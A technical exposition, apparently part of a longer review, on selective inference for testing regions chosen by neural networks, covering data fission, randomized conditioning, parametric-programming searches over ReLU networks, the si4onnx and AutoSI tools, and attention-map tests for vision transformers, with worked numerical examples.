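X_sel = X + τW and X_test = X − W/τ.

The real noise contributes Σ to the covariance between the copies, and the added noise, which enters with opposite signs, contributes −Σ, so the covariance is zero. Because the copies are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent. The network can pick a region from the first copy, and an ordinary test of that region on the second is valid, whatever the architecture. Neufeld and colleagues call this version data thinning and reserve "fission" for splits whose parts are dependent.

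The selection copy and the test copy are both noisier than the original data. With τ = 1, each has twice the original noise variance. In the example with 25 pixels, the standard deviation of the difference rises from 0.21 to 0.30, so an observed difference of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.093 instead of 0.018. A smaller τ reduces the noise in the selection copy but increases it in the test copy. At τ = 0.5, the variance is 1.25 times the original in the selection copy and 5 times the original in the test copy.

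In *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models*, Lei, Zhang and Cao (2026) tried fission with a neural network making the selection. Growth curve models describe how people change over time, such as how quickly their mathematics scores rise. The network used simulated data on 200 people to choose which of 500 personal characteristics to include in such a model. The researchers then computed 95% confidence intervals for the effects of the chosen characteristics. They repeated this 500 times for each combination of signal strength and correlation between characteristics.

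With fission, the intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time when the covariance was known and, in most settings, when it was estimated. Splitting the participants into two halves also worked, but it generally gave wider intervals and identified the relevant characteristics less accurately. When the signal was weak, ordinary intervals computed from the same data the network had used contained the true values well below 95% of the time. Their coverage remained too low even with samples of up to 1,000 people, and it fell further as the number of candidate characteristics grew.

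These results are encouraging for deep networks in general, because Lei and colleagues never had to work out which data would have led the network to the same choice. Applying the method to a single scan takes more care. They could estimate the noise covariance from repeated measurements of 200 people, but it can't be estimated from one image alone, so the estimate has to come from other scans. If it is wrong, the two copies are no longer independent and some of the double dipping returns.

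A more basic drawback for attention maps is that the network processes a noisier image than the one the doctor sees, so it may mark a different region, and the p-value then applies to that region. Another draw of the added noise could produce yet another region. Neufeld and colleagues raise this problem for biologists, who could apply the same procedure to the same cells and test different cell types. Lei and colleagues also applied their methods to the mathematics scores of 1,309 American students, using a decision tree instead of a network. Fission, splitting and ordinary selection each chose seven characteristics, but the sets were not identical. The selective test leaves the doctor's image and region unchanged, which is a strong argument for using it to judge a particular map.

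### The cost in power

The main objection to conditioning is that it can leave the test with very little information. In the threshold example, suppose Z has an unknown mean θ and the analyst wants a 95% confidence interval for it. If the observed value is 4.0, far above the threshold of 1.5, the conditional interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.0, close to the ordinary interval of 2.0 to 6.0. If the observed value is 1.6, the ordinary interval runs from −0.4 to 3.6 and the conditional one from about −35 to 2.6. The conditional interval is so wide because only scans with values above 1.5 are tested. When θ is far below zero, the values that pass are usually just above 1.5, so an observation of 1.6 is consistent with even a very low θ.

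Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that such intervals are infinitely wide on average, as Neufeld and colleagues report. The threshold example shows how this can happen even though each interval has a finite width. For an observation a small distance d above the threshold, the interval is roughly 3.7/d wide, so halving the distance doubles the width. Observations within half the distance are also about half as common, so each halving adds about the same amount to the average. Because the distance can be halved indefinitely, the average is infinite.

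A typical interval can still be useful when the average length is infinite. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, a decision tree divided 200 observations into groups, and the conditional intervals for the group averages were often extremely wide when the signal was weak. As the signal grew stronger, their median width fell below that of the intervals from data splitting and data fission. For a network's attention region, the objection matters most when a slight change in the image would have altered the region, because a large p-value may then reflect only the test's low power.

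One response is to add noise to the selection but not to the test. In randomized conditioning, which Tian and Taylor proposed in 2018, the analyst selects using a noisy copy of the data, as in fission, and then tests with all of the original data, conditional on that selection. This guarantees a minimum amount of information for the test, so the intervals' average width is no longer infinite. According to Neufeld and colleagues, even a very small amount of noise makes the intervals drastically narrower.

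To see what this gains in the threshold example, suppose the true mean of Z is 3, the significance level is 0.05, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. Selection requires the original value to exceed 1.5, except in the last two rows of the table, where the noisy copy must exceed 1.5 instead.

| Method | Real effects selected | Selected effects detected | Real effects detected overall |
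|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning without added noise | 93% | 66% | 61% |
| Data fission | 86% | 68% | 58% |
| Randomized conditioning | 86% | 80% | 69% |

Randomized conditioning does better than fission with the same selection because it also uses the information that selection left in the noisy copy. It does better than plain conditioning because the cut-off for Z falls from 2.71 to 2.40. One drawback is that the added noise lets 14% of noise-only scans reach the test instead of 7%, although the test still rejects only 5% of those that reach it. Another, which fission shares, is that the region comes from a noisier image. Randomized conditioning also needs a new calculation for each selection rule, which fission does not.

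The other response is to condition on no more than necessary, which leaves the image unchanged. Suppose the selection stays the same for every z above 1.5 and the observed value is 3.2. The one-sided selective p-value is then 0.010. An analyst who has checked only the stretch from 3.0 to 3.3 could condition on z lying in that stretch. The test would still be valid, but the p-value would be 0.24, because 3.2 is not unusual among values between 3.0 and 3.3. This over-conditioning is always tempting with neural networks, because their calculations are often easy to describe only over short stretches of the line.

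## Computing the p-value for networks made of piecewise-linear layers

For many networks, a finite number of runs on inputs X(z) = a + bz is enough to find the truncation region 𝒵 exactly, even though z can take infinitely many values. This is because the network's output is piecewise linear in z, with finitely many pieces.

### Why the network is linear in pieces

A convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it plus a constant. Along the line X(z), every pixel is a constant plus a multiple of z, so the output of a convolution has the same form. So does the output of fully connected layers, averaging and enlarging an image.

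The ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is linear as long as u keeps its sign. Max pooling returns the largest value in a small block of pixels, so it is linear as long as the same pixel has the largest value. For a block of four pixels, this condition takes three inequalities, one comparing that pixel with each of the others. In the 2021 version of their paper, Duy and colleagues mistakenly reverse these inequalities, which would select the smallest value.

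Batch normalization is linear only in evaluation mode, when it subtracts one constant and divides by another, both taken from averages stored during training. During training, it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, which change with the data. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) uses evaluation mode in a test for differences between groups of cells found with the help of a network.

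A chain of piecewise-linear layers is also piecewise linear. A small enough change to the image normally keeps every ReLU's input on the same side of 0 and every maximum in the same place, so the whole network acts as one linear function. Miwa and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on saliency maps that this holds for every value inside the network. A test can therefore handle maps drawn from the internal layers as well as maps based on the final output.

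### The inequalities from each layer

The computation carries two numbers for each unit, α and β, so that the unit's value at any z on the current piece is α + βz. At the input, these are the pixel's entries in a and b. A layer with weights W and constants c turns them into

α′ = Wα + c and β′ = Wβ.

A ReLU keeps α and β if α + βz is positive at the current z, and otherwise sets both to 0. This stays correct until α + βz reaches 0, at z = −α/β. Each ReLU adds one inequality with a single boundary point, and so does each comparison in max pooling. The current linear piece extends from the nearest boundary below the current z to the nearest one above it.

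Even a small network has many inequalities. If the first layer applies four filters to a 16 by 16 image, it has 1,024 ReLUs. Pooling their outputs in blocks of four adds 768 comparisons.

The rule that turns the output into a region adds more breakpoints. If pixel i has the score αᵢ + βᵢz and the threshold is τ, the pixel enters or leaves the region at z = (τ − αᵢ)/βᵢ. The region stays the same as long as no pixel crosses the threshold.

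Many maps are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which involves a division. Multiplying out removes it: the rescaled score of pixel i exceeds τ exactly when

Sᵢ > (1 − τ)S_min + τS_max,

where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest scores before rescaling. This is linear in z while the same pixels have the lowest and highest scores, which takes some further inequalities. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, cover rescaled maps, but the formula in their appendix swaps the two weights. Code that follows it would put the boundaries in the wrong places unless τ is 0.5.

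### Searching the line

The search for 𝒵, called parametric programming, moves from one linear piece to the next:

1. Start at a z so far below zero that noise practically never produces it.
2. Run the network on X(z) and find the interval around z on which the current linear piece holds.
3. Solve the threshold inequalities within that interval, and add to 𝒵 any values of z that give the observed region.
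4. Step just past the upper end of the interval and repeat from step 2, until z is so large that noise practically never produces it.
5. Join the intervals and compute the p-value from the bell curve restricted to them.

A made-up network with three ReLUs shows how this works. Along the line, an input's score is

s(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 2.9) − 0.2 × ReLU(3.5 − z),

and the analyst tests the input if the score is at least 1.1. The ReLUs switch on or off at 0, 2.9 and 3.5, so the search finds four pieces.

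| Linear piece | Score on the piece | Values of z with a score of at least 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| z below 0 | 0.2z − 0.7 | None |
| 0 to 2.9 | 1.2z − 0.7 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 2.9 to 3.5 | 2.2z − 3.6 | The whole piece |
| z above 3.5 | 2z − 2.9 | The whole piece |

Joining the last three rows gives a truncation region of z ≥ 1.5. If the observed z is 3, the one-sided selective p-value is

P(Z ≥ 3)/P(Z ≥ 1.5) = 0.00135/0.0668 ≈ 0.020.

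In practice the search covers only a limited range, outside which the probability is negligible. Duy and colleagues suggest 20 standard deviations on either side of zero, and Mizui and colleagues go 10 standard deviations beyond the observed value in both directions. The search takes a tiny step past each boundary only to reach the next piece, so it differs from testing a grid of values. It could still miss a piece narrower than the step, so the computed region is exact only up to numerical precision.

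The number of pieces determines the running time. A single line passes through very few of the 2¹⁰²⁴ on/off combinations that 1,024 ReLUs have in principle. The input to a first-layer ReLU is linear along the line, so that ReLU switches at most once. Deeper ReLUs can switch more often because their inputs have kinks. In Duy and colleagues' experiments on images of up to 1,024 pixels, the number of intervals grew almost linearly. Nishino and colleagues also had no trouble with running time, but they expect larger networks and datasets to need parallel computing.

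The search treats the network as fixed. How well the network was trained does not affect the test's validity, as long as the tested data were not used in training. If they were, the training becomes part of the selection, and Mizui and colleagues state that their theory does not cover that case. They train their encoder, the part of the network that compresses the data, on separate samples.

### What it costs to stop after one piece

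It is much easier to run the network once, at the observed image, and condition on the linear piece found there. In the example, the piece around z = 3 extends from 2.9 to 3.5, and the p-value becomes

P(3 ≤ Z ≤ 3.5)/P(2.9 ≤ Z ≤ 3.5) = 0.00112/0.00163 ≈ 0.68.

Both p-values are valid, but the second over-conditions by also holding the state of every ReLU fixed, which discards most of the evidence that 3 is a large value.

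The over-conditioned p-value can be smaller than the one from the full region. If the observed z were 2.85, near the top of the piece from 0 to 2.9, the single piece would give a p-value of 0.005 and the full region would give 0.033. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *si4onnx*, give a real example for an image of pure noise, with a p-value of 0.353 from the single piece and 0.429 from the full region. The analyst has to decide beforehand which one to report, because picking the smaller would be another selection.

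On average, though, over-conditioning loses power. With the full region, the 5% test again rejects whenever z exceeds 2.71. With single pieces, the test has to reject 5% of the noise within each piece, so it rejects when z is between 2.57 and 2.9, between 3.42 and 3.5, or above 4.23. An observation of 2.85 is therefore significant, while one of 3.0 is not. If the true mean of Z is 3, the single-piece test detects 28% of the real effects it tests, compared with the earlier 66% for the full region. A larger network cuts the line into shorter pieces, which reduces power further. If every piece above 1.7 were 0.6 wide, the single-piece test would detect only about 12%.

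Experiments on real data gave consistent results. Mizui and colleagues used an encoder to compress measurements of 1,000 genes in each of 1,500 immune cells, divided the cells into three clusters, and tested each gene for a difference between two clusters. When the cells were a mixture of three types, conditioning on a single interval found 436 significant genes for one pair of clusters, and conditioning on the full region found 639. When the cells were all of one type, the single interval found 5 for one pair, the full region found 34, and the naive test found 507. The researchers did not correct for the number of genes. At the 5% level, chance would produce about 50 significant results in 1,000, so the 34 genes are not evidence that the two clusters differ.

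The loss is even greater in Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*. They used the lasso to select features on seven public datasets, with the number of features chosen by cross-validation, and then tested one of the selected features. The test using the full region rejected in 30% to 84% of trials across the datasets. With a single interval, it rejected in only 2% to 8%, close to the 5% expected if no feature had any effect. Fitting a lasso involves a long series of comparisons, and holding all of them fixed leaves a very short interval.

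Over-conditioning did worse than the Bonferroni correction on all seven datasets. In the 2023 simulations of Miwa and colleagues, it did better than Bonferroni, which had the lowest power of the valid methods. The difference probably comes from the number of candidates, since ten features allow only 1,024 possible selections, far fewer than the possible regions in an image. For images, conditioning on a single piece can therefore be a workable fallback when the full search takes too long, but there is little reason to prefer it otherwise.

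### Segmentation networks

Duy and colleagues applied this search to a small segmentation network with two convolutions and one max-pooling layer. Tanizaki and colleagues had earlier tested regions found by older algorithms, but they had to condition on every step the algorithm took.

They simulated 120 noise images at each of four sizes, from 16 to 1,024 pixels. The selective test kept the type I error rate near 5%, while the naive test's rate was higher. But with only 120 images, a test with a true rate of 5% can easily show a rate anywhere from 2% to 9%. The full search had more power than conditioning on a single piece for true differences between 0.5 and 2 noise standard deviations. They measured power only on images in which the network found an object, so objects the network missed don't lower it.

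On real brain scans, the selective test had a reported false positive rate of 5.7% and a power of 68.3%. A permutation test, which shuffles the pixels and runs the network again, had a false positive rate of 64.0%. This comparison is hard to interpret because the true averages may differ even in a healthy scan. Shuffling also destroys the anatomy, so a permutation test can reject just because the pixels in a brain scan are not randomly arranged. The simulations are better evidence for the selective test because the null hypothesis is known to be true in them.

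### Saliency maps

Miwa and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to class activation mapping (CAM), which shows the parts of an image that support a given class in a convolutional network. CAM adds up the small feature maps from the last convolutional layer, weighting each by how much it counts towards the class. Because this is a weighted sum, the result is still piecewise linear.

Their test compares the salient region with the same pixels in a reference image, such as a scan of a healthy person. The line runs through both images, so raising the difference by 1 brightens the region by 0.5 in the new image and darkens it by 0.5 in the reference. Only the new image passes through the network, so only the changes to that image affect 𝒵. This comparison avoids some of the trouble with different tissues if the scans are aligned and healthy people have the same true average in that area. A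 second version tests whether any pixel in the region differs. Its statistic is the square root of a sum of squares, which follows a truncated chi distribution instead of a truncated normal one.

Miwa and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of noise images for each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. Both versions of the selective test controlled the type I error rate, but the naive test did not. With 1,000 pairs, chance moves the observed rate by only about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so this is a stricter check than the one for segmentation. In 256-pixel images with a real signal, the full search had the highest power of the valid methods at every signal strength.

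Nishino and colleagues moved from images to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A layer of their network gives each node a weighted sum of its neighbours' features and applies a ReLU. The edges are fixed and only the features contain noise, so the network is again piecewise linear along the line. The test compares nodes whose rescaled saliency is above 0.7 with those at or below 0.3, and leaves out the rest.

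In tests on 1,000 random graphs per setting, with 32 to 256 nodes each, the full search and the single-piece version both had type I error rates close to 5%. The full search had the most power. The Bonferroni correction almost never rejected the null hypothesis, because each node can be salient, non-salient or neither, so it has to correct for 3ⁿ candidates on a graph with n nodes.

They also tried the method on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 28 sensors. Each node represented a tenth of a second of data from one sensor, and edges joined neighbouring sensors and successive moments. The voltage is known to shift when a person sees an image they are looking for. In the published examples, the selective p-values were small for such images and large for others, while the naive p-values were small for both. These examples suggest that the test can detect this effect, but they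 do not measure how often it does.

### Software that derives the inequalities

For the segmentation test, a programmer had to derive the inequalities by hand for every new architecture. Miwa and colleagues replaced this with auto-conditioning, in which each type of layer has its own code for updating α, β and the current interval. The programmer can then combine layers freely, much as automatic differentiation lets people train new networks without deriving gradients by hand.

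The Python package si4onnx applies the same idea to any supported network saved in ONNX, a file format that the main deep-learning frameworks can export. The user supplies the network, the image, the noise variance and the rule for choosing a region. The package can compare the region with the rest of the image, nearby pixels or a reference image, and it accepts other linear contrasts. It also returns naive and Bonferroni p-values and offers the single-piece version. For networks that draw random numbers as they run, such as the variational autoencoder (VAE), the package can fix the random seed so that the same image always gives the same region.

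Katsuoka and colleagues checked si4onnx on three networks, running each on 500 noise images of 16 by 16 pixels:

| Network | How it chooses the region | What the region is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | High reconstruction error after blurring | The rest of the image |
| U-Net, a segmentation network | Output of at least 0.5 | Neighbouring pixels |
| Classifier with CAM | High rescaled saliency | The same pixels in a reference image |

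In all three cases the selective p-values looked uniform, and the naive ones did not. When the images contained a square that was three noise standard deviations brighter than the rest, the selective p-values were mostly small. The results appear only as plots comparing the p-values with a uniform distribution, without error rates. The printed example for the CAM test calls the VAE's model instead of the classifier, so users should check it before copying it.

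AutoSI, a method from August 2026, removes the need for layer-specific code. The user writes the selection algorithm as ordinary array code, and AutoSI stores every number in it as a ratio of two polynomials in z. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing these ratios gives another such ratio. Whenever the algorithm compares two numbers, AutoSI records the result as a condition on the sign of their difference. That sign can change only where the difference's numerator or denominator is zero, so a standard root-finding routine gives the ends of the interval. The search along the line then proceeds as before.

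The method of Katsuoka and colleagues applies to algorithms they call "rationally expressible", which are deterministic, always finish, compute only with arithmetic, and make every decision by comparing numbers. It covers selections that could not be handled by older exact methods, which required linear or quadratic inequalities. One such selection is a lasso tuned by comparing cross-validated R² scores (the share of variation that a model explains). With K folds of data, the comparison leads to polynomials of degree 4K, or 12 for the three folds they used. They prove that the p-values are exactly calibrated when the noise is Gaussian with known covariance, and error rates were close to 5% in simulations with 1,000 datasets per setting.

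A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling meets these conditions, but all the AutoSI experiments concern feature selection, so AutoSI's running time on a deep network is unknown. For now, si4onnx is the safer choice for the networks it supports.

### Layers that do not fit

A sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, causes no difficulty at the end of a network. Its output always rises with its input, so the output is at least 0.5 exactly when the input is at least 0, and si4onnx converts such thresholds automatically. The same reasoning applies to a final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, if the selection depends only on which class scores highest.

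The method fails when there is a curved function inside the network. For a sigmoid, Duy and colleagues and Nishino and colleagues suggest approximating the curve with many short straight segments. The p-value is then computed for a slightly different network, which the analyst can make as close to the original as they like. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It also has a single input, so the same approach should work, but it would require many more segments.

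Layer normalization and softmax attention are harder to handle. Layer normalization divides each unit's value by the standard deviation of the values in its vector, which is recomputed for each input, so it involves the square root of a quadratic function of z. Softmax attention divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, then multiplies the result by other values that also change with z. Duy and colleagues note that a softmax can in theory be approximated with straight pieces, but that this is difficult in practice because it has many inputs. Nishino and colleagues exclude graph transformers for similar reasons. AutoSI does not solve the problem either, because it does not support exponentials or square roots.

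A standard vision transformer contains GELU, layer normalization and softmax attention in every block, so the ends of 𝒵 have to be found numerically. Detectors that score an input by a squared distance are easier to handle because their conditions on z are quadratic and can be solved exactly.

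## Testing high-attention regions in transformers

For a vision transformer, one can easily check whether a particular z belongs to the truncation region 𝒵 by running the network on X(z) and seeing whether it marks the observed region. In their test, Shiraishi and colleagues make many such checks along the line, far apart where the region is stable and close together where it is about to change. They posted the method in January 2024 and published it that July at the machine-learning conference ICML under a slightly different title, *Statistical Test for Attention Maps in Vision Transformers*.

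### From attention weights to a region

Every step between the attention weights and the region matters to the test, because each one affects which images lead to the same region. In each head, the network multiplies every vector by two trained matrices to get a query and a key. One vector gives another a large weight when the first one's query and the second one's key have a large dot product. The table of weights for a head is

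A = softmax(QKᵀ/√D),

where the rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, and D is their length (16 in the standard model). The softmax replaces each entry s in a row with exp(s) and then divides by the row's total.

If Â₁ is the average of the first layer's heads, Â₂ the average of the second layer's, and so on up to Â_L, the layers combine into

R = (Â_L + I) ⋯ (Â₂ + I)(Â₁ + I).

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual connection. The first row of R belongs to the class token, and after its first entry it contains one score for each patch. Shiraishi and colleagues don't specify the order in which the matrices are multiplied, but the last layer must be on the left for this row to trace the class token's final value back to the patches.

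A made-up network with two layers and two patches shows what the product adds to the raw weights. In the second layer, the class token gives weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2. In the first layer, it gives 0.2 to itself and 0.4 to each patch, while both patches give 0.1 to the class token, 0.1 to patch 1 and 0.8 to patch 2. The scores are then

patch 1: 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.16

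patch 2: 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.32.

Patch 2 scores higher even though the class token gives patch 1 three times as much weight in the last layer. By then, the vector for patch 1 already contains a lot of information from patch 2.

Some versions of rollout halve each sum Â + I so that its rows still add up to one. This makes no difference here, because it only divides all the scores by the same number, which the rescaling cancels. The method enlarges the patch scores to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring patches. If A′ is the enlarged map, the final attention score of pixel i is

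Aᵢ = (A′ᵢ − min A′)/(max A′ − min A′),

and the attention region is M = {i : Aᵢ > τ}, with τ = 0.6 in all the simulations.

### Why the exact search fails

Along the line X(z) = a + bz, the patch vectors entering the first layer are linear in z. Queries and keys both change with z, so even without layer normalization their dot products are quadratic in z, and the softmax turns these into ratios of exponentials. The second layer takes exponentials of expressions that already contain such ratios, and the standard model has eight layers. The equation Aᵢ(a + bz) = 0.6 therefore has no closed-form solution.

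Shiraishi and colleagues replace the exact inequalities with one function for each pixel:

fᵢ(z) = τ − Aᵢ(a + bz) for pixels inside the observed region,

fᵢ(z) = Aᵢ(a + bz) − τ for pixels outside it.

A negative value means that the pixel is on the same side of the threshold as in the observed image. The region is unchanged exactly when all the functions are negative, so

𝒵 = {z : fᵢ(z) < 0 for every pixel i}.

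The same approach can handle further conditions, such as the predicted class. To condition on the class "tumour", the analyst can add the score for "no tumour" minus the score for "tumour" as another function that must be negative.

### Choosing the steps

The length of a safe step depends on how close the scores are to the threshold and how fast they can change. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on a function's rate of change. If fᵢ is −0.06 and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3 with respect to z, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. The table applies this to three made-up pixels at a point inside 𝒵.

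| Pixel | In the observed region? | Attention score | fᵢ | Lipschitz constant | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | No | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The region stays the same until the first pixel crosses the threshold, so the search can move ahead by the smallest of these distances, 0.2. Outside 𝒵 it can use the largest safe distance among the pixels on the wrong side, since a single such pixel is enough to keep z out of 𝒵. In symbols, with Lᵢ for the Lipschitz constant near the current point, the step is

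d(z) = min |fᵢ(z)|/Lᵢ over all pixels, if z is in 𝒵,

d(z) = max |fᵢ(z)|/Lᵢ over pixels with fᵢ(z) ≥ 0, if z is not in 𝒵.

The search runs from −S to S, where S is 10 plus the absolute value of the observed statistic. Each step is between ε_min = 0.0001 and ε_max = 0.2 long. Without the minimum, the steps would shrink towards zero near a boundary and the search would never get past it. If a point belongs to 𝒵, the method counts the whole step after it as part of 𝒵. It also adds a short interval around the observed value z_obs. In the experiments, whenever one point lay in 𝒵 and the next did not, the code found the boundary between them by repeatedly halving the gap.

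The true Lipschitz constants of a transformer's attention scores are unknown, so Shiraishi and colleagues guess them. At points more than 0.1 from z_obs, they assume the scores are nearly linear over the next 0.2 and set Lᵢ to ten times the current slope. They leave out any pixel whose score is moving away from the threshold, assuming it won't turn back within that distance. Closer to z_obs, where some scores are almost flat or wobble slightly, they set Lᵢ to 1.

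If the score is linear, the factor of ten makes each step cover a tenth of the remaining distance to the threshold. Approaching a boundary from 2 units away then takes about 80 steps, compared with 20,000 steps of length 0.0001. But the slope further along can exceed ten times the current slope. At a turning point the slope is zero, so the formula allows the longest step however close the score is to the threshold.

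Shiraishi and colleagues describe the value of 1 as highly conservative because attention scores lie between 0 and 1. That range limits how much a score can change but not how steeply. For example, a score that rose from 0.2 to 0.8 over a distance of 0.1 would have a slope of 6. Their main evidence for the guesses is plots for three noise images, each showing 50 of the 256 functions. The curves mostly had the expected shape, but they say it is unclear whether the guesses hold for every complex transformer, and that some may need a finer grid.

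The search requires the slope of every score with respect to the single number z. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute derivatives in deep learning, is inefficient here because it works backwards from one output at a time. Forward-mode differentiation carries the derivative with respect to z through the network along with the values, so one pass gives the slope for every pixel. Shiraishi and colleagues implemented forward-mode differentiation in TensorFlow for the components of a vision transformer and published the code, which can be used for other arrangements of the same components.

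### What the error bound guarantees

Their main theorem about the search compares the exact selective p-value with the one from the grid:

|p_selective − p_grid| = O(ε_min + exp(−S²/2)).

The first term comes from the shortest steps, which may straddle a boundary, and the second comes from the parts of the line beyond ±S. Since S is at least 10, the second term is below 10⁻²¹. O(…) means the error is at most a constant times the expression in brackets, once ε_min is small enough and S is large enough.

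The theorem assumes that the steps use true Lipschitz constants and that each fᵢ is differentiable and crosses zero only finitely many times, with a nonzero slope each time. Nobody checks these conditions for the trained network being tested, and the guessed constants do not meet the first one. Rescaling creates a kink in the scores whenever a different pixel becomes the highest or lowest, but the proof uses the derivatives only at the crossings, so kinks elsewhere do not invalidate it.

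Even if all the conditions held, the constant would be far too large for the bound to be of practical use. The proof gives it explicitly:

|p_selective − p_grid| ≤ (2/m²)(Cε_min + 2Φ(−S)),

m = φ(z_obs) × d_obs,

C = nKφ(0)(4L/h + 2).

φ is the height of the bell curve, Φ(−S) is the area under the curve to the left of −S, and d_obs is the step length at z_obs, at most 0.2. The image has n pixels, K is the largest number of times any one of the functions crosses zero, L is the largest Lipschitz constant, and h is the smallest slope at a crossing. L cannot be smaller than h. For a 256-pixel image with z_obs = 3, the most favourable values (K = 1, L = h and d_obs = 0.2) give a bound of about 156,000 on the difference between two p-values, although that difference cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require an ε_min of about 6 × 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁴.

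The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the grid becomes finer, but it does not show that the error is small at the settings people use. The error is probably tiny in most cases, because repeated halving locates each detected boundary precisely. But halving cannot detect a piece of 𝒵, or a gap in it, that lies entirely between two neighbouring grid points. Steps are never longer than 0.2, so any missed piece or gap must be narrower than that.

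Missing a piece of 𝒵 can still change the conclusion. Suppose 𝒵 consists of the values from 2.0 to 2.3 and from −2.5 to −2.35, and z_obs is 2.28. The correct two-sided p-value is 0.25. If the search misses the negative piece, which is only 0.15 wide, the p-value drops to 0.048 and the result becomes significant. Missing a piece close to zero makes the p-value too large. An analyst with a borderline result can guard against these errors by repeating the search with a much smaller ε_max, provided they report the p-value from the finer search whether or not it is significant.

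### Simulations

Since the theorem doesn't settle the matter, the case for the method depends mainly on simulations. Shiraishi and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 images of pure noise and 1,000 images in which a randomly placed area was brighter by between 1 and 4 noise standard deviations. They tested images of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 pixels and models of four sizes:

| Model | Layers | Length of each vector | Heads per layer | Parameters |
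|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 32 | 2 | 53,200 |
| Base | 8 | 64 | 4 | 405,000 |
| Large | 12 | 128 | 8 | 2.39 million |
| Huge | 16 | 256 | 16 | 12.7 million |

The experiments varied one factor at a time, comparing image sizes on the base model and comparing models on 256-pixel images. The largest model therefore never processed the largest images. The patches were at most 2 by 2 pixels, so the 64-pixel and 256-pixel images each had 64 patches and the 4,096-pixel images had 1,024.

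For each setting, Shiraishi and colleagues generated 1,000 noise images with the same true brightness everywhere and tested at the 0.05 level. The selective and Bonferroni tests kept the type I error rate within 5% in every setting, but the naive and permutation tests did not. The paper plots the rates without giving exact figures. They then ran the selective test on 10,000 noise images per setting, at levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and it again controlled the error rate. With 10,000 images, an observed rate of 5% varies by chance by only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so a numerical error large enough to matter at that level would probably have been visible. They also tried estimated variances and non-Gaussian noise, with less uniform results.

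The three noise images with plotted curves show how badly the naive test fails. The plots are centred on z values of 2.97, 3.48 and 3.16, apparently the observed statistics. The naive p-values are 0.003, 0.0005 and 0.0016, all highly significant even though the images contain only noise. The network had learned to look for bright areas, so here it probably attends to pixels that happen to be bright.

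Half of the settings used independent noise, and the other half used noise with a correlation of 0.5^|i−j| between pixels i and j, numbered row by row in one sequence. Two neighbours in the same row therefore have a correlation of 0.5, but in a 16 by 16 image a pixel and the one directly below it are 16 places apart, so their correlation is 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.00002. Noise in medical images is usually correlated in both directions, which these simulations do not cover.

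The power experiments used 1,000 images of 256 pixels for each of four signal strengths (1, 2, 3 and 4 noise standard deviations). The plots, which again lack exact figures, show that the selective test had much higher power than the Bonferroni test at every strength. Even the strongest signal is barely enough for a 25-pixel region to survive the Bonferroni correction, and only if the network marks exactly the right pixels. If the bright area has 25 pixels with a signal of 4, and the network marks 15 of them along with 10 ordinary ones, the expected difference is 2.23 and the expected statistic is 10.6. That would be highly significant for a region fixed in advance, but it is far below the 18.8 that the Bonferroni correction requires.

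Power here depends on the network as well as the test, because the test only assesses the region the network marks. If the network marks only half of the bright area, the difference between the averages inside and outside the region shrinks. The classifiers were also trained on this kind of signal, so a lesion unlike anything in the training data could be harder to detect. A rejection counts as a success even if the region misses the bright area, because the two averages still differ.

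### Running time

Shiraishi and colleagues compared the adaptive search with two simpler ones. One used steps of 0.001 everywhere, and the other steps of 0.0001 within 0.1 of z_obs and 0.01 elsewhere. If z_obs is 3, the search range is 26 units long, so the first needs about 26,000 runs of the network and the second about 4,600. The adaptive search needs at least 130, with the extra steps near boundaries adding to that number.

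The adaptive search was the fastest of the three in every setting, even though its smallest step was as fine as any in the other two. The time axis on the published plots reaches 3,000 seconds for the comparison of image sizes and 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, for the comparison of models. It is unclear from the description whether each time is for one image or a batch of 100, so it is safer to rely on the ranking than on the times. A hospital that tests one scan at a time might accept even an hour per test, but speed matters much more when checking calibration, which takes thousands of tests.

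### Brain scans

The brain-scan data comprised 939 images with tumours and 941 without. After training and noise estimation, 239 images with tumours and 141 without remained for testing. Shiraishi and colleagues show the results for five of each:

| Scans | Selective p-values | Naive p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Without a tumour | 0.114, 0.270, 0.765, 0.801, 0.869 | All 0.000 |
| With a tumour | 0.000, 0.000, 0.002, 0.003, 0.009 | All 0.000 |

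The selective test separates the two groups perfectly at the 0.05 level, while the naive test gives the same result for all ten scans. But five scans per group are very few. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, a test that rejected 45% of tumour-free scans would reject none out of five about 5% of the time. Results for all 380 remaining scans would give a much better estimate of how often the test rejects in each group.

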